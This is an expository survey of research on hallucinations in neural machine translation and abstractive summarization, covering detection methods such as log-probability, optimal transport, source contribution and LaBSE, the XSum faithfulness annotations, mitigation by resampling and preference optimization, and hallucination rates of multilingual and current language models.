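Most of the evidence so far comes from conditions that make hallucinations common, and much of it relies on automatic rules to identify them. It was unclear whether the same causes and warning signs applied to the rare hallucinations of a good system on clean, familiar text. Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) collected such hallucinations and had professional translators judge them.

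### Finding rare hallucinations

They trained a German-English Transformer on two thirds of a corpus of 5.8 million sentence pairs and kept the rest for analysis. After discarding pairs that a filtering tool rated poor, they had about 1.3 million sentences that were new to the model but similar to its training data.

There were too many translations to read, so Guerreiro and colleagues used ten detection methods to pick candidates. For each method, they generally took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 at random from the worst 5,000. Many selections overlapped, which left 3,415 translations. The translators judged 2,048 of them correct and 1,073 wrong in other ways, such as leaving out part of the source. The remaining 294 were hallucinations, of which 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

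Both translators annotated the same 400 translations to measure their agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment. The results for strong detachment are therefore less certain.

Hallucinations make up 8.6% of the sample, but this is not the system's overall rate, because the sample consists of translations that looked suspicious. The 294 hallucinations found are about 0.02% of all 1.3 million translations, or one in 4,400. The true rate is probably higher, since the translators saw only some of the suspicious translations and none of the rest.

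### Which warning signs worked

The model's log-probability for its own output, averaged over the tokens, was the simplest and best of the methods that need no reference translation. It did about as well as COMET, which uses a human reference.

Several older warning signs detected hallucinations poorly. Bérard and colleagues had seen hallucinations with most of their attention on the end-of-sentence token, but nearly all the translations with this pattern were correct. A related measure, the share of source words that receive little attention, worked better, but log-probability had already flagged most of the hallucinations this measure found. A test for repeated four-word sequences flagged 32 translations, all of them oscillatory hallucinations, but missed the other 54 hallucinations of that type.

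Surprisingly, COMET-QE, a version of COMET that works without a reference translation, missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations, though most of the translations it flagged were wrong. Counting a translation as suspicious only if both its log-probability and its COMET-QE score were low would have missed nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability alone found. Guerreiro and colleagues suspect that COMET-QE was trained on too few terrible translations.

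Later versions support this explanation. Most studies compare detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen other translation. Guessing scores 50 and a perfect detector scores 100. On the German-English sample, COMET-QE scored 70, while its successor CometKiwi, whose training data included hallucinations, scored 87. The largest version of the later *xCOMET* (2023) scored 90 without using references.

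### Optimal transport

Earlier attention-based detectors relied on someone's guess about what a bad attention pattern looks like. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* instead measures how far a translation's attention is from that of good translations. It averages the attention weights over all the output tokens, which gives each source token a share of the total. If we picture these shares as piles of sand along the source sentence, the distance between two patterns is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other.

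A simple version of the distance measures only how much attention would have to move for every token to have an equal share. Suppose the end-of-sentence token after "Wir haben ihn gefunden" has 80% of the attention and each of the four words has 5%. An equal share would be 20%, so 60% of the attention would have to move from the end-of-sentence token to the words, and the distance is 0.6.

A second version compares the translation's distribution of attention over the source words with those of up to 1,000 good translations of similar length. Its distance measure also counts how far attention must move to turn one distribution into the other. The detector averages the four smallest distances, so a translation looks normal if it resembles even a few good ones. The final detector uses the simple version for the most extreme cases and the second version for all others.

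### Source contribution and sentence similarity

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested two other approaches on the same translations. The first uses ALTI+ to measure how much the source contributes to each output token, then averages over the tokens. The second uses a separate model, such as LaBSE, that turns sentences in many languages into vectors and places translations of each other close together. If the vectors of the source and the output are far apart, the output may be a hallucination.

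The table gives the AUROC of five detectors, as the optimal transport study reports them. The first three use only the translation model itself.

| Detector | All hallucinations | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Oscillatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 83.4 | 95.6 | 80.2 | 71.1 |
| Source contribution | 84.3 | 98.2 | 73.8 | 71.4 |
| Optimal transport | 87.2 | 96.6 | 78.9 | 85.7 |
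| CometKiwi | 87.0 | 87.8 | 81.8 | 93.0 |
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 98.9 | 89.7 | 84.6 |

Source contribution is very good at finding fully detached hallucinations. When Dale and colleagues set each method's threshold to find 90% of them, 67% of the translations flagged by source contribution were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability. Source contribution does worse on partial hallucinations because tokens that depend on the source raise the average.

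Optimal transport detects oscillation well, partly because an output stuck in a loop is often too long for its source, which makes it unusual compared with good translations of the same length. It misses mild repetitions such as "design and design" and exact copies of the source, where attention moves through the sentence as it should.

### Why an outside model can do better

LaBSE encodes the source separately from the translation model. If the translation model's encoder misrepresents a sentence, the decoder may express the wrong meaning with normal attention, high source contribution and high confidence, but LaBSE is unlikely to make the same mistake. When a sentence has many good translations, the translation model gives each one a lower probability, but this does not affect LaBSE's score. Nobody has measured how much each of these advantages contributes.

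The outside model's training also matters. LaBSE was trained to rank the true translation of a sentence above wrong alternatives, which is close to the task of spotting a hallucination. LASER, which also compares sentence vectors but was not trained by ranking, scored only 79.4 in Dale and colleagues' test. A model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 90.9 when they used it to check both whether the translation followed from the source and whether the source followed from the translation.

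The sample may exaggerate the advantage of newer methods. It deliberately includes the worst false alarms of the ten original methods, including log-probability, but nobody searched for the false alarms of LaBSE or source contribution. But the sample also contains only hallucinations that the original methods helped to find, which favours the original methods.

Even the best single detector, LaBSE, would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. When set to find 90% of the hallucinations in the sample, it also flags 27% of the other translations. At that rate, it would raise 900 correct alarms and about 270,000 false ones in a million translations containing 1,000 hallucinations. The real number of false alarms should be lower, because most of the correct translations in the sample had been scored as suspicious by at least one detector.

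Detectors make different mistakes, so combining them helps. Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, put the scores of several detectors on a common scale and added them. This raised the AUROC to 94.1 and lowered the false alarm rate from 27% to 17%. Combining only the best pair of detectors already gave an AUROC of 93.3.

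### Replacing flagged translations

A system that detects a probable hallucination can translate the sentence again. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations with low log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each with dropout switched on, and kept the one with the highest COMET-QE score. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by about two-thirds. In one example, the source sentence was about a camper van with a shower. The original translation praised friendly staff and a clean room, while the replacement was about the van and correctly said that it had enough room for two.

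They conclude that most hallucinations come from "bad luck" during generation rather than a deep fault in the model. "Luck" is slightly misleading, because the original translations came from beam search, which would produce the same hallucination every time. But the experiment shows that small random changes to the network are usually enough to get a good translation, so the model had not simply failed to learn how to translate these sentences.

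Dale and colleagues compared ways of generating alternative translations and choosing among them. Dropout worked better than search methods designed to produce varied output. Three annotators then judged the results for 200 sentences, 55% of which had originally led to hallucinations. Choosing by COMET-QE, source contribution or LaBSE reduced hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, with LaBSE slightly ahead. COMET-QE worked well here even though it is poor at detecting hallucinations, probably because choosing a translation requires recognizing the best one rather than the worst.

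### Detectors trained on artificial errors

Another approach is to train a detector on artificial errors. Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, wanted to mark individual hallucinated words. They removed words from human translations and had the language model BART fill the gaps without access to the source. They labelled the changed words as hallucinated and trained a multilingual model to recognize them.

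They tested the detector on Chinese-English translations of patents and COVID-19 texts, in which three annotators had marked the unsupported words. Its F1 score was 66 out of 100 on translations from a Transformer trained from scratch and 42 on those from a pretrained model, which hallucinated less. F1 combines the share of flagged words that are hallucinated with the share of hallucinated words that are flagged. On news summaries from four systems, the detector scored between 55 and 66.

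Zhou and colleagues also used the detector during training. They trained a translation system partly on machine-made translations and ignored the loss on words the detector had flagged, a form of loss truncation applied to single words. BLEU rose from 19.3 to 20.3, and the share of hallucinated words fell from 10.0% to 6.4%. However, both percentages came from the detector used in training, so the drop may partly reflect the system learning to avoid whatever the detector flags.

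On the German-English sample, this kind of detector was among the worst at finding hallucinations, and most of the translations it flagged were correct. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that it was trained on fluent sentences with a few words changed, which are very unlike detached translations. It was the best of the methods that don't use references at finding mistranslated names, which do resemble its training examples.

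*Fact over Fiction* follows a similar approach for Sinhala-English and reports an F1 of 84, but on test data with the same artificial errors. When the Sinhala sources were shuffled or removed, the detector did no better than chance at finding corrupted sentences, so it had not merely learned to recognize odd English. Its labels still mark some good paraphrases as errors, such as "stated" where the reference has "said".

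Xu and colleagues had more success with artificial examples, probably because theirs were real outputs of the translation model. They trained their classifier, which has fewer than 400 parameters, on hallucinations that the model produced when they altered the source. They then tested it on unaltered but unfamiliar text, and bilingual annotators judged the translations.

| Detector | German-English, EU law | English-Chinese, TED talks |
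|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 37.7 | 49.8 |
| COMET-QE | 82.4 | 89.4 |
| LASER | 89.5 | 75.3 |
| Large model trained on artificial errors | 45.6 | 93.3 |
| Xu and colleagues' classifier | 91.4 | 96.5 |

Log-probability did no better than guessing, although it had done much better on the German-English sample of familiar text. Xu and colleagues found that it could be low for faithful translations with rare words and high for hallucinations made up of common ones. Both problems should be worse on unfamiliar text, where even a good translation contains words to which the model assigns low probability.

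They also translated 10,000 ordinary English news sentences into Chinese. Nine of the 20 translations that their classifier ranked most suspicious were hallucinations. Of the 12 translations that both their classifier and the large model flagged, 10 were hallucinations, so at least one in 1,000 of this system's news translations was hallucinated.

### Eighteen translation directions

All of these results come from a few language pairs. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they hold more widely, using a 600-million-parameter version of the multilingual model NLLB. It covered 18 translation directions, including some into and out of Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. Professional translators annotated between 144 and 197 translations for each direction. Some translations were chosen at random and others because a detector had flagged them, so here too the share of hallucinations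 does not show how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use.

Many of the hallucinations occurred on very short or odd inputs. For example, when translating from English into Spanish, the model turned a bare date and time into a sentence about a social security bill.

The ranking of detectors changed. On a variant of AUROC that also accounts for severity, log-probability averaged 79, LaBSE 78 and source contribution 74. Optimal transport averaged 53, close to chance, although Dale and colleagues had reproduced its original result on the German-English sample to within two points. In NLLB, most attention heads put about 75% of their weight on the end-of-sentence token whether or not the translation is good, but leaving that token out did not help.

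LaBSE and most other outside models did much worse on languages with little data, probably because their own training data included too little of them. The exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, which builds on an encoder for a very large number of languages. It matched the best detectors on widely used languages and beat them on those with little data. An outside model therefore has an advantage only if it handles both languages well.

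For marking individual words, source contribution did better than log-probability, and combining the two worked better still. For widely used languages, it also helped to compare each word's probability with its probability when the source is empty, much as van der Poel and colleagues had done for summaries.

### What held up on natural text

Dale and colleagues also produced artificial hallucinations with the same model. They weakened the influence of the source by multiplying the output of every cross-attention layer by 0.3, and had the resulting translations annotated in the same way. These translations contained more hallucinations and omissions. Earlier studies of source contribution lacked an experiment like this. It shows that weakening the source's influence can cause hallucinations, although Dale and colleagues did not compare it with an equally large change elsewhere in the network.

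This experiment does not show that natural hallucinations start with a weakened source. Source contribution scored 83 on the artificial hallucinations and 74 on the natural ones, while log-probability scored 72 and 79. If natural hallucinations generally came from a weakened source, each detector's scores on the two sets should have been closer.

The German-English results nevertheless show that fully detached natural hallucinations typically have low source contribution. Xu and colleagues had found no drop in source contribution in hallucinations caused by altered sources, but they used a different attribution method and another language pair. They instead found a static pattern of source contributions, which also held for unaltered text.

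Uncertainty was also linked to hallucination on familiar text, but not to every kind. *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* includes a test on Nepali-English translations, where nearly all of the 30 hallucinations were oscillatory. Log-probability had an AUROC of 26, so the model was usually more confident in its hallucinations than in its other translations. Once a phrase has started to repeat, the next repetition is probably easy to predict.

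The German-English sample only partly supported memorization as an explanation for hallucinations. Few of its fully detached translations copied a whole training reference, unlike those from models trained on planted repeated pairs, but many contained long fragments of text that was frequent in the training data.

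## Human annotation of machine-written summaries

A summary has to leave out most of its source, so a missing detail is not necessarily an error, as it would be in a translation. Additions are also harder to judge in summaries. A translator who adds a fact has made a mistake even if the fact is true, but a journalist summarizing an article about "Mr Juncker" may help readers by adding that he is president of the European Commission.

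Researchers who study summaries call a summary faithful if the source supports everything in it, and factual if everything in it is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) measured both properties in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. They note that researchers disagreed about whether a summary may include true information that is not in the source, and argue that it may if the information improves the summary.

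### The XSum annotations

Maynez and colleagues used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles. Each article is paired with a one-sentence summary, which is the introduction that the journalist put at the top. Such short summaries are relatively easy to annotate, and a system cannot do well on XSum by copying a sentence from the article.

For 500 test articles, they compared these references with the output of four systems trained on XSum: a recurrent network that can copy words from the article, a convolutional network, and two Transformers. One Transformer started from random parameters and the other from those of BERT, a model pretrained on a large amount of text. They left out a fifth system, based on an early GPT model, because it scored poorly on automatic metrics.

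Three trained annotators marked every passage that the article did not support. They labelled a passage intrinsic if it misrepresented something in the article and extrinsic if it added something. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common, so the hallucination percentages are, if anything, too low. Annotators then checked the hallucinated summaries against the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. A summary counted as true only if all three judged all of it to be true.

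| Origin of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Hallucinated but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with copying | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 5.4% |
| Transformer | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 4.6% |
| Pretrained Transformer | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 7.8% |
| Human references | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not checked |

One of the articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The recurrent network generated a summary in which "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The Transformer without pretraining described Sadiq Khan, Goldsmith's likely Labour rival, as a former mayor. The pretrained Transformer correctly identified Goldsmith as a candidate in the election.

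Few of the summaries with added information (extrinsic hallucinations) were true. The share was about 10% for the pretrained Transformer and 3% to 7% for the other systems.

### How the references teach a model to add

More than three quarters of the human references contained something that the article did not support. Maynez and colleagues presumed that these references were true but did not check. The figure is high because XSum uses an article's introductory sentence as the reference and the rest of the article as the source, and the introductory sentence often gives a full name, a place or a date that the rest does not repeat.

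Maximum likelihood training rewards a model for adding details that the article lacks if the reference summaries do the same. Suppose 1,000 training articles mention a politician only by surname, and the reference adds a first name in 800 cases. The model's loss is lowest if it gives first names a total probability of 80% where the summary names the politician, even if it can't predict which first name is right. It may have learned a famous politician's first name from other articles. For an obscure politician, it might divide the 80% among three names, with 30% for the most likely. The surname alone gets only 20%, so the most probable output includes a guessed name. "Nigel Goldsmith" looks like such a guess, since the article mentions UKIP, whose best-known leader was Nigel Farage.

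By this account, a model learns how often journalists add information but doesn't learn the knowledge they draw on to do it. The table fits this explanation well, because the systems hallucinated in 73% to 79% of their summaries and the journalists did in 77% of theirs.

Comparisons between datasets support the same conclusion. In *FEQA* (2020), human judges found faithfulness errors in more than half of the sentences from two systems trained on XSum. Systems of the same design were much more faithful when trained on CNN and Daily Mail articles, whose summaries stay close to the articles' wording. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* cites an earlier analysis, whose dataset also uses CNN and Daily Mail articles, in which 25% of summaries from three systems contained hallucinations. But in these comparisons, the test articles and the style of summary differ as well as the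 training data. The experiment that trained models on equally large cleaner and noisier parts of XSum is better evidence that the references are a cause.

Only 7.4% of the reference summaries contained an intrinsic hallucination, significantly fewer than the 17% to 20% of summaries from the systems. Some of these hallucinations in the references are mild, such as "President Obama" for an article that mentions Obama and the presidency without connecting them. The systems' higher rates must come largely from their own failures to represent or combine what is in the article, rather than from the references.

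### What pretraining changed

The two Transformers had nearly the same design, so comparing them suggests what pretraining contributed. With pretraining, the share of hallucinated summaries fell from 79.3% to 73.1%, while the share that were faithful, true or both rose more, from 25.3% to 34.7%. Pretraining seems to have improved the accuracy of hallucinated content at least as much as it reduced hallucination. The differences in intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations were not statistically significant when each type was considered separately.

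The percentages also don't measure how much of each summary is hallucinated. Slightly more of the pretrained Transformer's summaries contained an extrinsic hallucination than the copying network's (64.1% against 63.3%), but its unsupported passages were shorter. The annotators marked 9,302 words as extrinsic in the Transformer's summaries and 12,075 in the copying network's.

### Hallucinated but factual

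*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, by Cao, Dong and Cheung, reports more favourable results. They trained BART on XSum, generated 800 summaries, and checked each of the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in them.

| Type of entity | Share |
|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 67.7% |
| Not in the article, but true | 15.5% |
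| Not in the article, and false or impossible to verify | 14.8% |
| Misrepresents something in the article | 1.9% |

About half of the added entities were therefore true, compared with the 10% of summaries that Maynez and colleagues found for their pretrained system. BART is a stronger model, but the two studies also counted different things. Maynez and colleagues counted a whole summary as false if it contained one false detail, even if another addition was true. They also judged entire passages, which averaged six words or more, and a sentence can describe something that never happened even if all its names are correct.

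Cao and colleagues then asked where BART had learned the true additions. They trained two copies of BART further, one on XSum and the other on CNN and Daily Mail articles. Each learned to fill in a missing entity, given the article and the rest of the summary. The two models gave similar probabilities to entities that the article supported. But many of the true additions were probable under the XSum model and very improbable under the other.

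To check this, they looked up the ten most similar training articles in each collection. Entities that the XSum model strongly preferred appeared an average of 2.19 times in the similar XSum articles and 0.77 times in those from CNN and the Daily Mail. Entities it did not prefer appeared about equally often in both (2.85 and 2.46 times). Much of the added knowledge therefore seems to come from the XSum training set rather than from pretraining. The difference in probability may also arise partly because the CNN and Daily Mail model had learned to use only names from the article, so it could give a correct outside name a low probability even if it had seen that name in pretraining.

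The same kind of comparison can help separate true additions from false ones. Cao and colleagues calculated each entity's probability given the rest of the summary, with and without the article. False additions tended to have low probabilities in both cases, while true additions, like supported entities, were usually probable given the article. A model's confidence is therefore a better indicator of whether an entity is true than of whether the article supports it. Checking whether the entity appears in the article was 92.9% accurate at identifying support, and the full method reached only 93.1%.

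The full method was 91.0% accurate at judging truth, compared with 81.3% for word matching. But when it had to sort entities into supported, true and false, it recognized only 56% of the false ones.

Cao and colleagues also used the detector to penalize false entities during training. The share of entities the detector rated as true rose from 82.8% to 90.1%, with little loss in ROUGE. Two outside measures of faithfulness are a fairer test, because the model was trained to satisfy the detector. These rose from 25.9 to 26.5 and from 34.6 to 37.3, gains similar to those from loss truncation.

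### Overlap scores and entailment

ROUGE was a poor guide to faithfulness. The "Nigel Goldsmith" summary shared words such as "London" and "mayor" with the reference, so it scored 45.7 for single-word overlap, well above the best system's average of 38.4. Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' judgments, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

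| Automatic score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, single words | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word vectors) | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |

The entailment score comes from a classifier that estimates whether a summary follows from the article. It did best even though the classifier was trained on pairs of single sentences. The question-answering score measures whether questions generated from the summary have the same answers in the article. It failed partly because the questions could miss the error. One garbled sentence described a coal mine that collapsed because of the loss of a coal mine. The question generated from it was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer was "coal" in both the summary and the article.

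Maynez and colleagues also used entailment to choose among summaries. For each article, they picked whichever of the four systems' summaries the article most strongly entailed. Of the chosen summaries, 31.5% were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the pretrained Transformer alone, but ROUGE fell from 38.4 to 35.9. They warn that a system could easily exploit an entailment score by copying the article's first sentence, which the article always entails.

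Their annotations are still used to test newer models. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, includes 1,250 of them in a task where the model decides whether a summary is faithful.

### Comparison with the causes found in translation

False pairs in translation corpora and additions in XSum's references affect a model through the same training objective, but false pairs are usually a minority, whereas most of XSum's references contain an addition. The most probable summary therefore often contains one too. This helps explain why hallucinations are normal output for a system trained on XSum but very rare for a good translation system on familiar text. Filtering XSum is also harder, because removing every reference with an unsupported passage would discard about three quarters of the data.

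Weak use of the source explains these false summaries less well than it explains detached translations. The summaries were nearly always on the right topic, so the article must have influenced them. Maynez and colleagues suspect that intrinsic hallucinations come from a poor representation of the article and extrinsic ones from a decoder that behaves like an ordinary language model, but they did not examine the networks' internals. The copying network had the lowest rate of extrinsic hallucinations and the highest rate of intrinsic ones, though most of its differences from the other systems were not significant. This suggests that a model can take more words from the source and still combine them incorrectly.

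The study did not vary exposure bias or the search procedure, so it offers no evidence on either. Uncertainty matters in both tasks, and van der Poel and colleagues tried to use this for summaries by favouring the source when the model was uncertain. But a model may assign true statements that are not in the source as high a probability as supported content, so a penalty on uncertainty would leave many of them in the summary.

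### Summaries by current language models

People now usually get a summary by giving a general language model a text and an instruction, which can forbid additions, without training the model on a collection like XSum. The best-known test of how well models comply comes from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations. Its current version uses more than 7,700 unpublished articles on subjects such as law, medicine and technology, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara instructs the model to use only the given passage, not to infer anything, and to keep the summary below 20% of the passage's length. An automatic detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and those below 0.5 count as hallucinated.

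When Vectara introduced this version, soon after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the best result, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. For May 2026, CodingFleet lists 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7.

These rates depend heavily on the choice of articles. On Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* of August 2025, which used an older and easier set, the best models had rates of 0.6% to 0.8%. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, give the median length of the older articles as 217 words. They also tested the open version of Vectara's hallucination detector on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on faithful summaries,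 ranged from 52.6% to 76.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest figure comes from summaries chosen partly because this detector and others disagreed about them. Several of these researchers work for Vectara, which makes their criticism of its detector more credible. The new test uses a commercial version of the detector, which may be better.

Even a fairly good detector can distort a low hallucination rate. Suppose 5% of a model's summaries contain a hallucination, and the detector catches 70% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, but it flags 13% of all summaries instead of 5%. Differences of one or two percentage points between models may therefore reflect which styles of summary the detector tends to flag. The ban on inference also complicates comparisons, because even a correct conclusion drawn from the passage is not allowed.

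The share of summaries that annotators label as hallucinated depends on whether true additions count. Tamber and colleagues describe FaithBench, in which annotators judged summaries that ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote of 75 articles. Of the 750 summaries, 53% contained a contradiction or an unsupported claim that readers would not want, and another 11% contained only additions that general knowledge supports. These percentages don't indicate rates in ordinary use, because the articles were ones on which detectors often disagreed. Harmless additions were still a minority of the clear cases, as they had been in 2020.

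A summary with one unsupported sentence is unfaithful, but annotators who give one label to a whole summary may pass it because most of it is right. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, looked for such cases in four benchmarks by having five language models check each sentence. In one benchmark, all five flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. In the other three, the share was 2% to 14%. A person reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences across the four benchmarks and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their summaries were one sentence long and annotators marked individual passages.

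Small studies with human checks also find unsupported claims. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025), 12 of 40 answers to questions about a supplied set of documents contained a hallucination. These were 6 of 15 answers from ChatGPT, 4 of 10 from Gemini and 2 of 15 from NotebookLM, which cites passages from the documents. With so few answers, the differences could be due to chance. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator rated 51 pairs of clinical trial summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on six aspects of faithfulness. The lowest average score was for unsupported claims, at 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 is best.

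The task differs somewhat when a system finds its own sources. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of Google's AI Overviews in which about one in nine claims lacked support in the cited pages. Some of these claims may be true but wrongly cited. The figure counts claims rather than summaries, so it is not comparable with Vectara's.

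Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human summaries with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models on five datasets. Annotators rated the human summaries as more faithful and more informative, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. The human summaries also scored higher on four automatic methods that check claims against outside knowledge.

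On one dataset, science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone. The instructions for that dataset had invited writers to explain technical terms, and the human summaries regained their lead when the check allowed outside knowledge. Liu and colleagues conclude that people more often add true context on purpose, while models more often invent it, and that testing only for faithfulness therefore penalizes human writers more.

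## Observation of multilingual systems and of language models that translate

Most of the translation systems described so far handle one language pair, usually one with plenty of training data. Newer systems cover a hundred or more languages with a single model, and many people now translate with general-purpose language models. Outsiders cannot retrain or inspect commercial models, so researchers mainly have them translate a lot of text and count the failures.

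The broadest count of hallucinations is from 2023, when Guerreiro and colleagues tested M2M-100, a family of encoder-decoder models that Meta trained on 7.5 billion sentences from the web. They tested versions with 418 million, 1.2 billion and 12 billion parameters, along with SMaLL100, a 330-million-parameter model distilled from the largest. Each model translated 2,009 Wikipedia sentences between English and 32 other languages, in both directions. The researchers used ALTI+, the measure of source contribution, to find detached hallucinations and the test for repeated four-word sequences to find oscillatory ones.

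The table gives the share of translations flagged, averaged over the directions in each group. Low-resource languages are those with little training text, such as Welsh, Pashto and Tamil.

| Model | Low-resource, average | Low-resource, median | Medium, average | High-resource, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMaLL100 | 2.35% | 0.57% | 0.055% | 0.005% |
| M2M, 418 million | 15.20% | 2.86% | 0.254% | 0.025% |
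| M2M, 1.2 billion | 12.53% | 1.42% | 0.110% | 0.010% |
| M2M, 12 billion | 11.22% | 2.19% | 0.034% | 0% |

The average hallucination rates for low-resource languages are several times the medians, so a few translation directions with very high rates account for much of the averages. Detached hallucinations were more common in low-resource languages, while most hallucinations in the other groups were oscillatory.

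The rates for high-resource languages depend partly on the detector's cut-off, which Guerreiro and colleagues set so that 0.02% of translations between these languages fell below it. They chose that figure because earlier studies had reported hallucination rates of about that size. A rate near 0.02% for these languages is therefore close to an assumption. But the cut-off cannot explain why the rates for low-resource languages are hundreds of times higher.

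Some of the low-resource cases may be false alarms. Ferrando and colleagues had found that the source generally contributes less to translations into Zulu and Xhosa, so a fixed cut-off could flag acceptable translations. Guerreiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping flagged translations that LaBSE or CometKiwi rated highly. Low-resource directions with more flagged translations also had clearly lower overall quality for the M2M models (correlations of −0.80 to −0.85), which suggests that the detector mostly caught real failures.

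### Direction, subject matter and toxic text

Hallucinations were more common in translations out of English than into it. The smallest M2M model hallucinated in 1.8% of translations into English and 6.2% of translations out of English, and the mid-sized model's rates were 2.3% and 4.1%. Rates could be far higher between two languages other than English if the model had trained on few or no sentence pairs for that direction. The mid-sized model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu.

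Unfamiliar subject matter, by contrast, made little difference. On 2,100 sentences about COVID-19, the largest model hallucinated in 0.6% of translations to and from low-resource languages, compared with 1.0% for Wikipedia sentences in the same directions. In the domain shift experiments, models trained only on medical text hallucinated on about a third of unfamiliar text. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that M2M's web data covers so many subjects that little text falls outside it. If so, the earlier results apply mainly to models trained on narrow data.

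Guerreiro and colleagues checked the hallucinations against lists of toxic words and found matches in more than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil. The same toxic sentences appeared for different source sentences and in different models. The researchers then searched the web corpora behind the training data and found reference translations that matched the toxic outputs exactly.

This is good evidence of where the sentences came from, and it resembles the experiment in which models learned repeated false targets word for word. It doesn't explain why a model produced a particular toxic sentence for a particular source. SMaLL100 reproduced its teacher's toxic outputs, so distillation can pass them on.

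### Altered sources and a second system

Guerreiro and colleagues also ran their perturbation test in 31 languages, this time including ChatGPT (the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5). Neither ChatGPT nor the three M2M models hallucinated in the five high-resource languages. In low-resource languages, the largest M2M model hallucinated at a rate of 0.30%. Perturbation was about as likely to cause a hallucination in sentences that a model had translated well as in those it had translated less well.

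ChatGPT had a lower hallucination rate for low-resource languages (0.06%) than for medium-resource ones (0.18%), the reverse of the usual pattern. These percentages correspond to only about 5 and 42 outputs.

In many of its failures, ChatGPT did not carry out the task. When asked to translate a sentence into Vietnamese, it replied in Vietnamese that the sentence was in English and so could not be translated. When asked for Lithuanian, it translated the instruction and left the sentence in English. It also produced a classic detached hallucination, turning a sentence about the use of Italian and Latin that began with a stray "or" into a Croatian sentence about mysterious figures behind the Spartacist League. Asking again nearly always gave a better translation.

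A second system can also retranslate the source when the first one hallucinates. Within the M2M family, this worked better for oscillatory hallucinations than for detached ones, which Guerreiro and colleagues attribute to the models' shared training data. Systems from outside the family helped more. NLLB, a multilingual translation model, generally gave better replacements than ChatGPT for low- and medium-resource languages, while ChatGPT almost eliminated oscillation. The outside systems differed from M2M in design as well as training data, so the comparison cannot show that the training data explains their better results.

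### Training a language model to avoid hallucinations

Replacing bad translations as they occur requires a detector and a second attempt each time. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, moved this work into training. They used ALMA-7B-R, a version of Llama 2 trained extensively for translation, to translate millions of English news sentences into Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian and Chinese. They flagged probable hallucinations with BLASER 2.0-QE, generated 40 new translations for each, and used LaBSE to select the one closest to the source. If that translation passed the detector, they paired it with the flagged one for training. The number of pairs ranged from 671 for German to 8,349 for Chinese.

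Leaving aside a weighting for how much the two translations differ in quality, the loss for a source x is

loss = −log P(good | x) − log σ(β · log [P(good | x) / P(bad | x)])

Here σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the comparison. The first term is the ordinary maximum likelihood loss on the good translation. The second is 0.69 when both translations are equally probable and approaches zero as the good one becomes more probable than the other.

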